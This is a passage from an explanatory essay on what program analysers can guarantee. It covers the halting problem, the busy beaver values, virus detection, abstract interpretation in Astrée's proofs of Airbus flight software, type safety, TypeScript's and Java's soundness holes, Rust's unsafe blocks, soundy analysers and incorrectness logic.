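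Longer tests never removed all the errors for secrecy. The secrecy test compared what a program had published by the cut-off when the secret was 0 and when it was 1. However long the test ran beyond 64 steps, it wrongly failed between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on program length. With a cut-off of 4,096 steps, it wrongly failed 5,434 programs. Each of these published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead. Comparing only the part of the output that both runs had reached would remove these false alarms, but it would also pass a program that publishes a value for one secret and nothing for the other.

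### Almost every machine falls off the tape

The experiment covers short programs in one small language. A theorem from 2006 appears to go much further. By that theorem, an algorithm can decide, for almost all programs in a standard model of computing, whether the program halts. *Universality and Almost Decidability*, a 2015 paper, calls a problem "almost decidable" if an algorithm can solve every case in some decidable set that contains nearly all the problem's cases.

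The model is the Turing machine, which has an endless tape divided into cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of n states, and its program is a table. For each state and each symbol it reads, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state, which may be "halt".

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013), a later version of the 2006 paper, considers a machine whose table entries are all chosen at random. Whenever the machine enters a state for the first time, it uses an entry it has not used before, so the head is equally likely to move left or right. If the table is large, the machine is very unlikely to return to an earlier state in its first few steps, so the head moves at random at first.

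In this model the tape has a left end, where the head starts. If the head moves off that end, the machine breaks down, which doesn't count as halting. A random walk that begins at an edge eventually steps over it with probability 1. Half of all machines move off the end on the first step, and roughly another eighth on the third. As n grows, the share of machines that do so before repeating a state approaches 100 per cent. An algorithm can identify these machines, which never halt, by running each machine for at most n steps.

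The theorem is true because the head of nearly every random machine falls off the end of the tape almost at once, so we learn little from it about programs that do anything useful. The proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions, since the head then has no edge to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov leave open whether the theorem holds for such tapes. In every version, though, about 13.5 per cent of large random tables never mention the halt state, so it is easy to tell that those machines never halt.

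A claim about "most programs" means little without a description of how the programs were chosen. For example, far more texts in the programming language C++ contain syntax errors than don't. If we count a faulty text as a program that does nothing, an analyser can judge almost every C++ program correctly by detecting that it doesn't compile. The share of hard cases can also be made as large or small as we like, because for any undecidable set of numbers there is an equally hard set that makes up any chosen share of the numbers.

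### Every five-state machine

The busy beaver problem covers every program of a given size rather than a sample. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked which n-state Turing machine runs longest before halting when started on a tape of zeros. S(n) is the number of steps that machine takes. Anyone who knows S(n) can tell whether an n-state machine halts on that tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. So no algorithm can compute S(n) for every n.

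Some individual Busy Beaver values can still be proved. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The following year Allen Brady, who had established the fourth value, predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. An online collaboration proved that it is in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the contributors had no academic affiliation.

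There are about 16.7 trillion five-state tables. The collaborators reduced them to 181,385,789 machines by filling in a table entry only when a run reached it and ignoring differences in how the states are named. They then passed the machines through a series of small analysers, which they called deciders. Each decider returned "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown" for each machine, and the unknowns went to the next decider.

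| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Short runs and loop detection | 175,373,810 |
| Finding a closed set of situations without a halt | 6,011,759 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Reusing the proof for a nearly identical machine | 24 |
| Individual proof | 13 |

The loop detector looks for a situation that recurs, in the same place or shifted along the tape. The methods in the second row look for a set of situations that contains the starting one, contains no halting one, and is closed, meaning a step from any situation in the set leads to a situation in the set. A machine that starts in such a set can never leave it, so it never halts. The set may include situations the machine never reaches. These don't invalidate the proof, and including them often makes the set much easier to describe than the machine's actual run.

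No decider worked on the last 13 machines. One of them runs for more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it enters a loop, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine. The formal proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. The collaborators wrote the whole proof in Coq, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a formal proof.

The project produced a correct verdict for every machine of one size, but it had to invent new methods for the machines that existing methods couldn't settle.

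### Six states

Some six-state machines halt, but only after too many steps to simulate. The current record-holder, which BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* dates to June 2025, halts after more steps than a tower of tens (10 to the power 10 to the power 10, and so on) whose height is itself an enormous tower of tens. Such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025).

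Other six-state machines may never halt, but proving it would mean solving an open mathematical problem. The best known, Antihydra, was identified in June 2024. It computes a sequence that starts at 8, in which each number is one and a half times the previous one, rounded down to a whole number. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202. Antihydra halts if, at any point, the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

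The rule amounts to a counter that goes up by two at each even number and down by one at each odd number. The machine halts if the counter ever falls below zero. In simulations, the counter has passed a billion. If odd and even numbers appeared at random with equal chance, it would tend to keep climbing. On that assumption, Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that Antihydra ever halts at less than 1 in 10<sup>224,000,000</sup>. But a fixed rule determines the numbers, and nobody has proved that the counter can't fall below zero. The Collatz conjecture, which concerns a similar rule (halve even numbers, triple odd numbers and add one), has remained unsolved for decades.

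*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,094 six-state machines were still unsettled in August 2026. The busy beaver community had recognised 18 of them as "cryptids", machines like Antihydra for which halting depends on a mathematical problem believed to be hard. The paper's AI system found exact arithmetical rules for eleven more, with formal proofs that the rules describe the machines correctly. Dos Santos and colleagues classify these eleven as cryptids only provisionally, because the community has yet to judge how hard the resulting problems are. BusyBeaverWiki has since put the informal count of unsettled machines at 998.

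Blanchard and colleagues estimate that about 33 billion six-state machines remain after the same kind of reduction, so only about one in 30 million is unsettled. But nobody designed Antihydra to be difficult, and people who set out to build a hard machine don't need many more states. A 25-state machine searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and a 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the second search never ends, but ZF cannot prove this, so it cannot prove the value of S(748).

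### Random, ordinary and hostile authors

How much the limit matters therefore depends on who writes the program. For most random programs, a few steps are enough to see what they do. Ordinary programs are longer and run for longer, but their authors usually have a reason to believe they work, such as the countdown in the writer's loop. An analyser may be able to reconstruct that reason, and if it can't, the programmer can rewrite the code to make it easier to follow, whereas a hostile author wants the analyser to fail.

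Computer viruses, programs that spread by inserting copies of themselves into other programs, are the classic hostile case. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) argued that defending against them is infeasible in large classes of systems. His proof starts by assuming a detector that can always correctly classify a program as a virus or harmless. He then describes a program, which *Cure of Computer Viruses* sets out in a few lines, that runs the detector on itself. The program infects nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus and infects other programs if the detector classifies it as harmless, so the detector is wrong either way, just as `stops` was wrong about `contrary`.

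The proof only rules out a detector that makes neither kind of error. A detector that blocks every program able to modify other programs would catch every virus, including Cohen's, but it would also block software installers and many programming tools. Evans (2017) concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends redefining the problem and looking for solutions that work well in practice.

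Real attackers don't need Cohen's construction, and many instead obscure their code by rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. A scanner that searches for the text of known viruses may then find nothing, because it checks only syntax, which the attacker has changed. If the code contains a condition whose result is always the same but hard to work out, an analyser that reasons about behaviour has to allow for both outcomes. Enough such conditions make its description of the program too vague to rule out much.

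Running the suspicious program in a sandbox avoids much of this problem, since the program has to carry out its real instructions in order to do harm. But it can wait until the observation period is over, or behave well while it detects signs of being watched. A longer test takes more of the defender's time, and the attacker may only have to change a number to make the program wait longer. A defender also cannot treat all obscured code as malicious, because some companies obscure legitimate software to protect it from copying.

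The defender is better off if it can refuse programs it can't verify. The program's author must then write code that the checker can prove safe, and obscuring the code only makes rejection more likely. Linux takes this approach with small programs that extend its kernel, the core of the operating system. As Pérez-Acle notes, its verifier admits only the extensions it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are harmless.

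## How do analysers and type checkers reach verdicts they can guarantee?

Linux's verifier can refuse any extension it fails to prove safe, but its method of proof must always finish. One such method, abstract interpretation, runs the program on rough descriptions of its values. Type checking instead restricts what programmers can write so that checking each piece of the program separately is enough. Either method can guarantee that the programs it accepts are safe, but it will also reject some harmless ones.

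### Running a loop on ranges

Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, gave the first of these methods its general theory, including ways to finish in finite time when the descriptions would otherwise go on changing forever. For numbers, the simplest useful description is a range, or interval. [0, 10] stands for every whole number from 0 to 10, and [0, ∞) for every whole number from 0 up. Here is a loop to try it on:

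```
i = 0
while i < 100:
    i = i + 1
```

The computer repeats the test `i < 100` after every pass, so the analyser looks for one range that covers every value `i` has at that test.

| Round | Range of `i` at the test | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | the starting value |
| 2 | [0, 1] | 0, and 0 + 1 |
| 3 | [0, 2] | 0, and [0, 1] + 1 |
| 4 | [0, ∞) | widening |
| 5 | [0, 100] | narrowing |

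After the third round, another 98 rounds would bring the range to [0, 100]. The range would then stop growing, because only values up to 99 pass the test and adding one gives at most 100. But a loop that counts to a billion would need a billion rounds, and the analyser would never finish on a loop that counts forever.

Widening lets the analyser jump ahead. For ranges, the usual rule is to move any bound that is still changing straight to infinity. Each bound can make that jump only once, so the ranges soon settle. Here the upper bound has moved from 0 to 1 to 2, so the range becomes [0, ∞).

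The range [0, ∞) was a guess, so the analyser checks it by running the loop once on the whole range. The test lets [0, 99] through, and the body turns it into [1, 100]. Including the starting value, 0, gives [0, 100]. This lies within [0, ∞), so the guess covers every pass.

The check has also produced a better range than the guess. Using such a result to tighten a bound is called narrowing, and here it gives [0, 100] at the test. This is safe because, at the test, `i` either has its starting value or is one pass on from an earlier value, and [0, ∞) covered all the earlier values. The loop ends only when `i` is at least 100, and the only such number in [0, 100] is 100. The analyser has therefore found the exact final value without running the loop a hundred times.

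Narrowing doesn't always recover the precision lost by widening. In the writer's program, the loop test limits `days` but not `weeks`, so `weeks` stays at [0, ∞), which is why the analyser warned about the division.

### Why no real value escapes

The guarantee rests on one condition that every step of the analysis must meet: the computed set has to contain every real value. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, write it as an inclusion between sets. Let A be a description and γ(A) the set of all situations it covers. Let S be a statement of the program, and S♯ the analyser's rule for that statement. The rule is sound if

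S(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(S♯(A)).

In other words, running the statement on any situation that A covers must give a result that the new description covers. The new description may cover other situations too. For `i = i + 1` and the range [0, 99], the answers [1, 100] and [0, 500] are both sound. The answer [1, 99] is unsound because it leaves out 100, the result when `i` is 99.

Widening must combine two descriptions into one that covers everything either of them covered, and repeated widening must stop changing the result after finitely many rounds. Narrowing must keep everything that both the old and new descriptions cover.

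If every rule is sound, so is the whole analysis. The description then covers a closed set of situations, meaning that the program starts inside the set and no step leads out of it. If no situation in the set makes a division fail, no division fails in any run of the program. The Busy Beaver collaborators used closed sets in the same way to prove that machines never halt.

The analyser's rules must describe the computer's arithmetic, which is inexact. Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and they round after each operation. A sound analyser has to round its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, or its range could exclude a value the program can produce.

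### A warning about a number that is always zero

Extra situations in a description cause false alarms. Suppose `x` comes from outside and lies in [0, 10]:

```
y = x
z = x - y
print(1 / (z + 1))
```

`z` is always 0, so the program always computes 1/1. An analyser that records only ranges gives `y` the range [0, 10] as well. It then calculates the range of `z`. The lower bound is the smallest `x` minus the largest `y`, and the upper bound is the largest `x` minus the smallest `y`, which gives [−10, 10]. Then `z + 1` lies in [−9, 11], which contains 0, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. Its ranges don't record that `x` and `y` are always equal, so it allows for impossible cases such as `x` being 3 while `y` is 4. Range analyses of neural networks lose information in the same way, as a later section explains.

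An analyser can avoid this by also recording bounds on the differences between variables. After the first line, it records that `x − y` is at most 0 and at least 0. At the second line, it uses these bounds to calculate that `z` must be 0, so it gives no warning. The best-known example of this approach is the octagon domain, which records facts of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. In two dimensions, these facts outline a shape with at most eight sides, which is where the name comes from.

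Octagons need many more bounds than ranges because they cover pairs of variables. Ranges need two bounds per variable, so a program with 10,000 variables needs 20,000 bounds at each point in its text. Octagons need up to 2n² bounds for n variables, or 200 million for the same program, and the time to process them grows with n³.

In the repaired version of the writer's program, which caps the day number at 363, the division is safe because `days + 7 × weeks` never exceeds 363. Octagons can't prove this because they can't express a bound that multiplies a variable by 7. The polyhedron domain can, because it allows any linear inequality among any number of variables, but the computation it needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

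Sometimes a simple technique is enough. Astrée, an analyser for flight software, tracks when one variable is a copy of another, so it can simplify `x - y` to 0 before doing any arithmetic on ranges. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) reports that pairs of lines like `y = x` and `z = x - y` occur in automatically generated programs.

### Every useful vocabulary fails somewhere

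Each richer vocabulary removes some false alarms, but none removes them all. *Analyzing Program Analyses* (Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato, 2015) calls an analysis complete for a program if its result is the tightest description, in the chosen vocabulary, of what the program really does. Any warning it then gives about a question the vocabulary can express is a real one. The paper proves that every vocabulary a computer can work with is incomplete for infinitely many programs, apart from two trivial cases. One describes every set of values exactly. The other has a single description, "anything at all", which is always the tightest one available.

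With ranges, one line is enough to see why. Suppose `x` is either 0 or 2, and the program is:

```
if x == 1: x = 5
```

This line never has any effect, because `x` is either 0 or 2 and the line changes it to 5 only when it is 1. But the tightest range containing 0 and 2 is [0, 2], which also includes 1. The analyser must therefore allow for the change to 5, and its final range is [0, 5]. If the next line divides by `x - 5`, the analyser will give a false alarm about division by zero.

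The general proof extends this to any vocabulary. When a vocabulary can't describe a set of values exactly, its description also covers some stray value c. We can then choose a value b outside the description and write a program that turns c into b but leaves the values in the set unchanged. When run on the set, this program never produces b, but the analyser has to allow for b because the description includes c. Adding statements that do nothing gives infinitely many such programs. The proof assumes that the analyser uses the best possible rule for every statement, so better rules would not help.

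More ordinary code has the same problem. Giacobazzi and colleagues give a loop that starts with `x = 9` and subtracts 2 while `x` is above 0, so `x` goes through 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 and always ends at −1. A range also includes the integers between these values, so the analyser can't rule out 0 and puts the final value in [−1, 0]. If the loop subtracts 1 instead, `x` doesn't skip any integers, and the analyser gets the right answer.

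Precision also depends on how the programmer wrote the program. If `y` is 2 and `z` is 3, then `y * z` and `y * (z - 1) + y` are both 6. An analyser that records only whether each number is negative, zero or positive can determine that the first expression is positive, since a positive times a positive is positive. It can't determine the sign of the second because it can't determine the sign of `z - 1`. Rewriting a program can therefore create or remove a false alarm without changing the program's behaviour. In *Abstract Extensionality*, Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues (2020) found that the programs on which a non-trivial vocabulary is imprecise are enough to express every computation. They connect this with techniques for obscuring code.

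Giacobazzi and colleagues also rule out a general method for telling when an analyser's warnings are trustworthy. No procedure can list all the programs on which a given non-trivial vocabulary is complete, or all those on which it is incomplete. Giacobazzi and colleagues do provide proof rules that can establish completeness for some programs. A tool could use these rules to rank its warnings, putting those certified as real at the top. In the later *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation*, Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues require precision only on particular inputs, because hardly any vocabulary is precise on all of them.

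The theorem applies only to analysers that must handle every program. Blanchet and colleagues point out that for any finite collection of programs, some vocabulary gives full precision. They looked for one that would work for a whole family of programs, including programs nobody had written yet.

### No alarms on an airliner

The analyser Astrée was designed for control software of the kind that flies an aircraft. Such a program runs an endless loop in which it reads its sensors, computes, sends commands, and waits for the next clock tick. Airbus generates most of this code automatically from engineers' diagrams. Astrée accepts only part of the C language, excluding features such as unlimited recursion and memory requested while the program runs.

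Astrée tries to prove that no run-time error can occur. These errors include division by zero, reading or writing outside an array, results too large for the number format, and other operations that the C standard leaves undefined. The proof doesn't establish that the aircraft responds correctly to the pilot, because that would need a separate specification.

In many uses, a modest rate of false alarms does no harm. For example, a compiler that can't prove a check unnecessary leaves it in. False alarms matter more in verification, because somebody has to investigate every alarm. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that a 5 per cent false alarm rate on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would require several person-years of manual proof.

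The analyser's developers began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so nearly every alarm had to be false. They traced alarms back to their causes, improved the analyser, and ran it again. One cause often produced dozens or hundreds of alarms. On a 132,000-line program, they cut the number of false alarms from 1,200 with the first version to 11 by the time they published.

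Some of the causes were counters that record how often an event occurs. A range analysis finds no limit to the count, so it warns that the counter could overflow. But the counter goes up at most once per clock tick, so the length of the flight limits the count. The team had the analyser compare each variable with the number of ticks so far, and asked the user for the largest possible number of ticks.

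Analysing digital filters required new mathematics. A filter smooths a signal by computing each output from the previous two. If X is the latest output, Y the one before it, and t the contribution of new input, the next output is aX − bY + t. In one example, a is 1.5, b is 0.7, and t lies between −1 and 1. If we know only that X and Y lie between −M and M, the next output could be as large as 1.5M + 0.7M + 1, which is more than M. The range therefore grows at every step, and the analyser warns of overflow. Octagons fail too. Cousot and colleagues explain that the filter turns and shrinks the set of possible pairs (X, Y) slightly at each step, so some corner of the turned shape always sticks out of the original.

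Keeping Q = X² − aXY + bY² below a fixed bound confines the pair (X, Y) to an ellipse, which has no corners. With no new input, replacing (X, Y) with the next pair, (aX − bY, X), multiplies Q by exactly b. So each step multiplies √Q by √b, about 0.84, and the new input adds at most 1. If √Q starts below 1/(1 − √b), about 6.1, it stays below that forever, and the output stays between −13.8 and 13.8. The argument works whenever 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b. Astrée recognises filters in the code and applies the formula, with an allowance for rounding.

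The analyser limits the computation octagons require by applying them only to small groups of variables that the code uses together. Cousot and colleagues report that groups contain three or four variables on average and that the number of groups grows in proportion to the program's length.

In November 2003, two years after the project began, Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 has no run-time errors. The program was 132,000 lines long and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC, according to the development team's web page, *The Astrée Static Analyzer* (École Normale Supérieure). By 2005, Cousot and colleagues had reported no false alarms on programs of 70,000, 226,000 and 400,000 lines. The longest took just under twelve hours to analyse. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports that analysing the A380's flight control code took 14 hours,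 also without a false alarm.

### What it took to reach zero

Those figures come from the last run of a long series. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris, two engineers at Airbus, describe the earlier runs, which analysed a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each took about six hours, and the first gave 467 alarms.

Many of these alarms came from a routine that the program used in several places. Its input lay between about −5,000 and 6,700, but the analyser calculated that its output could be as high as 1.4 million. When the program used the routine a second time, the range grew to include the largest number the format can hold. The analyser was widening too often, and the engineers had no setting that could stop this. Astrée's developers had to add an option that made it widen half as often, which reduced the number of alarms to 327.

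The next batch of alarms came from a function that looks up values in a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. In the table the engineers examined, each entry exceeded the previous one by more than 1, so the difference was never zero. But the analyser kept one range for "an entry" and another for "the next entry", and because the two ranges overlapped, it could not rule out a difference of zero, as in the `x - y` problem. The engineers added a directive telling Astrée to analyse each position in the table separately, and 11 alarms remained.

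At least one of the 11 was real. The program divided 460,800 by the sum of two hardware inputs, after checking that each was at least 25. The hardware can change such inputs at any moment, including between the check and the division. Delmas and Souyris write that the count finally reached zero but don't describe the last steps.

They conclude that engineers without special expertise can get to zero alarms. Their own account only partly supports this, since they needed the developers' help on this program and again on another. They also warn that any change to a program may make the analyser too imprecise for it, and they advise buyers of such a tool to expect to work closely with the supplier.

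The guarantee also depends on the code and assumptions the engineers gave Astrée. Astrée can't read assembly language, so they rewrote or removed some functions that used it. They also specified that sines and cosines lie between −1 and 1, and supplied the range of every sensor input. If a sensor ever delivers a value outside the range they supplied, the proof no longer applies.

Leaving even one alarm uninvestigated also weakens the guarantee. When Astrée warns about an operation, it analyses the rest of the program as if the operation had succeeded. Suppose a program writes to slot `i` of a list with four slots, where `i` may be as large as 10, and then divides by `x`, which is 1. Astrée warns about the write but not the division, even though a write outside the list could overwrite `x` with 0 and make the division fail. So the division is safe only if the warning is false or somebody fixes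 the fault behind it.

The method has had less success outside its family of programs. A successor called AstréeA analyses software in which several tasks run at once. *INS*, a page from ANR, the French research agency that funded it, reports that after four years the tool could analyse an Airbus program of 1.6 million lines, "albeit with many alarms". Astrée itself has been on sale since 2009. *Fast and sound static analysis*, from its vendor AbsInt, reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology determined in 2020 that Astrée meets its criteria for sound analysis.

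### Types as a restriction on the language

Astrée's developers tailored the analyser to programs that Airbus already had. A programming language's designer can instead allow only programs that a simple check can handle.

A type checker describes each value by its type, such as "number" or "text", and applies a rule to each construction in the language. For example, if `a` and `b` are numbers, then `a + b` is a number. No rule covers adding a number to a piece of text, so the checker rejects any program that contains such an addition. Type checking is also a way of running a program on descriptions, and *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 2014) lists automatic type inference among the method's applications. Checking is usually fast because the descriptions are so coarse, and where programmers declare the types of a function's inputs and result, the checker can examine each function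 on its own.

A program is well-typed if the rules accept it. A language is type-safe if well-typed programs never get stuck, meaning that they never reach an operation to which the language gives no meaning. The standard proof has two parts:

- Progress: a well-typed program that has not finished can always take another step.
- Preservation: if a well-typed program takes a step, what remains is still well-typed and has the same type.

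For example, the rules accept the expression `(2 + 3) + 1` as a number. Progress means that it can take a step, to `5 + 1`. Preservation means that this is again a well-typed number, so it can take another step, to 6, and the program is finished. The same argument repeats for longer programs. The set of well-typed programs plays the same part here as the range [0, ∞) did for the loop, because the program starts inside the set and no step leads out.

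Type safety guarantees only that the language defines what happens next, which may be an error. The writer's program, for example, is well-typed but still crashes on day 364. Languages such as Python and Java define division by zero as an error that stops the program in an orderly way, and the progress theorem for such a language counts this as a permitted outcome.

The checker also refuses programs that would have done no harm:

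```
if 1 < 2:
    n = 5
else:
    n = "five"
print(n + 1)
```

Python, which doesn't check types in advance, runs this and prints 6. An ordinary type checker rejects it, because `n` is a number on one branch and text on the other, and the checker doesn't determine which branch will run. A more sophisticated checker could handle `1 < 2`, but not every condition. If the last line of `combined` were `print("five" + 1)`, deciding whether that program is harmless would again require solving the halting problem. A type checker doesn't have to decide this, because it rejects the program whether or not that line would ever run.

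Programmers put up with a check that rejects so much because they can usually write the same thing in another way. In this example, deleting the branch that never runs is enough. Airbus's engineers did not have this option, since they had to analyse the code as it stood.

### Languages in which everything stops

A total language accepts only programs that finish on every input. Examples are Agda and the language inside Coq, the proof assistant that the Busy Beaver collaborators used. These languages have no unrestricted loops. A function may call itself, but only on a smaller piece of its input. For instance, a function can find the length of a list by calling itself on everything after the first item and adding one. A list has finitely many items, so the calls must end, and the checker can confirm this from the program's text alone.

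Coq needs this restriction to be trustworthy. In Coq, a proof is a program, and the statement it proves is the program's type. If a program could run forever, somebody could "prove" that 0 equals 1 by writing a function that is declared to return such a proof but only calls itself. The function would never return a value of the wrong type, because it would never return at all, but a checker that accepted it would accept a proof of any statement.

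Like any sound checker, this one rejects some harmless programs. One common way to sort a list is to pick an item, divide the others into those below and those above it, and sort each group the same way. This always finishes, because each group is shorter than the original list. But the groups are newly made lists, not pieces of the old one, so the function fails the basic check. The checker will accept the function if the programmer supplies a proof that the groups are shorter.

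No amount of extra proof recovers everything, though. Suppose that a total language contained its own interpreter, a function `run(text, data)` that returns whatever number the program with that text returns on that data. Then somebody could write this in the same language:

```
def more(text):
    return run(text, text) + 1
```

When `more` is given its own text, it returns `run(more, more) + 1`, where `more` inside the call stands for that text. But `run(more, more)` is by definition the number that `more` returns on its own text, so that number would have to be one greater than itself. In an ordinary language there is no contradiction, because the call never finishes. In a total language every call finishes, so `run` can't exist there.

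An interpreter for a total language always finishes, because every program in the language does. People can write this useful function in other languages, but not in the total language itself. A total language therefore excludes some useful functions that always finish, not just awkward ways of writing them.

The guarantee of termination also has limits in practice. A total language can express functions that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute, and knowing that these will eventually finish is of no practical use. Many useful programs, such as Airbus's control loop, should not stop, so total languages usually treat such a program as an endless series of responses and require each response to arrive after finitely many steps.

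### Holes on purpose and holes by accident

Designers sometimes decide that soundness would refuse too much. TypeScript, Microsoft's extension of JavaScript, adds types to a language whose programmers had long managed without them, and its designers state openly that a sound type system is not one of their goals. The checker accepts this:

```
const numbers: number[] = [1, 2]
const mixed: (number | string)[] = numbers
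mixed.push("three")
numbers[2].toFixed()
```

The second line gives the list of numbers another name, under which it may hold numbers or text. The third line adds the text "three". Both names refer to the same list, so the last line takes out "three" and tries to format it as a number, and the program crashes.

A sound checker would have to reject part of this code, most likely the second line. But that line is harmless if the program only reads the list under its new name, as JavaScript programs often do. TypeScript allows the line so that it rejects fewer programs, and it occasionally misses a fault as a result. Java's arrays have the same loophole, but Java checks the type of each item stored in an array while the program runs, and stops with an error if the type is wrong.

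Java's designers meant its type system to be sound, but in 2016 Nada Amin and Ross Tate showed that neither it nor the type system of Scala, a related language, was sound. They wrote a short Java program that could turn a value of any type into any other type, such as a number into text, without an explicit conversion.

A Java programmer can define a type whose values can exist only if, say, every B is also an A. If a program has a value of this type, the checker takes it as evidence that every B is an A and lets the program use a B as an A. But Java also has a special value, `null`, which means "nothing here" and which the checker accepts in place of nearly any other value. Amin and Tate's program supplies `null` as the evidence that every number is a piece of text, and the checker accepts it.

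The features involved had been in Java since 2004. In the meantime, researchers had published correct soundness proofs, but for simplified versions of the language, some of which left out `null`. In practice the damage was small, because the Java virtual machine, which runs Java programs, makes its own checks and stops the faulty program with an error.

Rust, a language for software that needs close control of memory, requires programmers to mark code that falls outside its checker's guarantees. The checker guarantees that ordinary, unmarked code never uses memory after giving it up, and that two parts of a program never alter the same data at the same time without coordination. To do this, it rejects a good deal of harmless code. For example, a programmer may want two parts of a program to alter separate halves of a list. The halves don't overlap, but the checker treats the list as a single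 thing and rejects the code.

Rust's standard library provides this function anyway, using a block marked `unsafe`. Inside the block, the programmer may use a few operations that the checker can't verify, such as accessing memory through a raw address. The checker's other rules still apply. The library first tests that the splitting point lies within the list, then creates the two halves inside the block. Programmers who call the function don't need an `unsafe` block of their own.

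Rust therefore guarantees that ordinary code causes no memory errors, provided that the people who wrote the unsafe blocks got them right. Anyone reviewing a program for such errors can search for the word `unsafe` and start reading there, although a block may also rely on the ordinary code around it. For instance, if the library's test of the splitting point were wrong, that error outside the block would cause damage inside it.

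## How often are analysers wrong in practice, and why are they still used?

Rust's designers confined the gaps in its guarantee to blocks that anyone can search for. Most industrial analysers also have deliberate gaps, but nothing in the analysed program marks them. Livshits, Sridharan and eight colleagues (*In Defense of Soundiness*, 2015) knew of no sound tool that could analyse whole industrial programs in a mainstream language. Astrée is only a partial exception, since it excludes some features of C.

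### Lines that analysers ignore

Python's `exec` and JavaScript's `eval` take a piece of text and run it as program code. Three lines are enough to show the difficulty:

```
pace = 4
exec(message)
print(100 / pace)
```

If `message` comes from outside, it could be `pace = 0` or any other program, so a sound analyser has to assume that every variable may hold any value after line 2. It will warn about line 3 and about nearly every division and list access in the rest of the program. Running `message` might also have replaced some of the program's functions, so the analyser cannot determine what later calls do.

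An analyser that treats line 2 as if it did nothing keeps `pace` at 4 and gives no warning. It misses the fault if `message` is `pace = 0`, but its description of the rest of the program stays useful. Livshits and colleagues found that nearly all published analysers of whole programs make this choice for some features:

| Language | Features that analysers commonly ignore | What the analysis then misses |
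|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | Jumps out of one function straight back into an earlier one; memory addresses that the program calculates | Changes to data anywhere in memory |
| Java and C# | Reflection, which lets a program choose by name, while running, which code to use; calls to code in other languages | Often much of the program, and its effects on the rest |
| JavaScript | `eval` and code loaded during the run; data passed through the web page | Code that runs, and routes by which data travels |

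Handling these features soundly would also slow the analysis. If a call could reach any of 10,000 functions, the analyser has to follow all of them, and the sets of possibilities it tracks may grow until it runs out of time or memory.

The manifesto calls an analyser "soundy" if it covers most of a language soundly but deliberately ignores a few well-known features. Those features can affect a lot of code. Most JavaScript programs above a certain size use `eval`, and an analyser that ignores reflection would probably miss most of Eclipse, a large programming environment written in Java. A guarantee that is "sound apart from `eval`" may therefore apply to very few real programs. Livshits and colleagues acknowledge this and ask researchers to list what their tools ignore and measure how much it matters. They still defend the practice because many uses don't need soundness. For example, an editor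 that suggests how to complete a line does little harm if it occasionally misses a possibility.

### Proving that a fault is real

If an analyser will miss some faults anyway, its designers can aim to guarantee instead that every fault it reports is real. In 2019 Peter O'Hearn, then at Facebook and University College London, published a theory of how to do this, called incorrectness logic. In an abstract that Bruni and Gori (2024) reproduce in their lecture slides, he observed that programmers who want correctness may still spend most of their time reasoning about incorrectness.

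The logic reverses the condition for soundness in the previous section. There, the new description had to cover every situation that a statement could really produce. In incorrectness logic, every situation in the new description must be one that the statement really can produce:

γ(S♯(A)) ⊆ S(γ(A)).

For `i = i + 1` and the range [0, 99], the answers [1, 100] and [1, 50] are both allowed, but [0, 500] is not, because no value in [0, 99] leads to 0 or 500.

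An analyser that follows this rule may discard possibilities at any point. It can explore one branch of an if-statement and skip the other, or stop following a loop after a few passes. If a crash is still in its description at the end, some starting situation leads to that crash. *On Extending Incorrectness Logic with Backwards Reasoning* (Verbeek, Sefat and colleagues, 2025) describes the bugs that such a tool reports as reachable.

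But then a program can still have bugs even if the analyser gives no warning. In the writer's program, an analyser that follows the loop for at most ten passes covers only days 0 to 76, so it misses the crash on day 364.

Le, Raad and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, built an analyser called Pulse-X on this theory and found 15 new bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Pulse-X examines functions separately, and a function may crash on an argument that the rest of the program never passes to it. They therefore reported only faults that occur however the function is called.

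Facebook's engineers did something similar with RacerD, a tool for finding places where two parts of a program use the same data at the same time without coordination. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), they dropped the goal of proving that a program has no such faults and instead proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of the tool reports only real faults.

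### Eight real faults in 58 warnings

Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, of which 10 are faulty. An analyser warns about 80 per cent of the faulty functions and 5 per cent of the clean ones.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty functions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Clean functions | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

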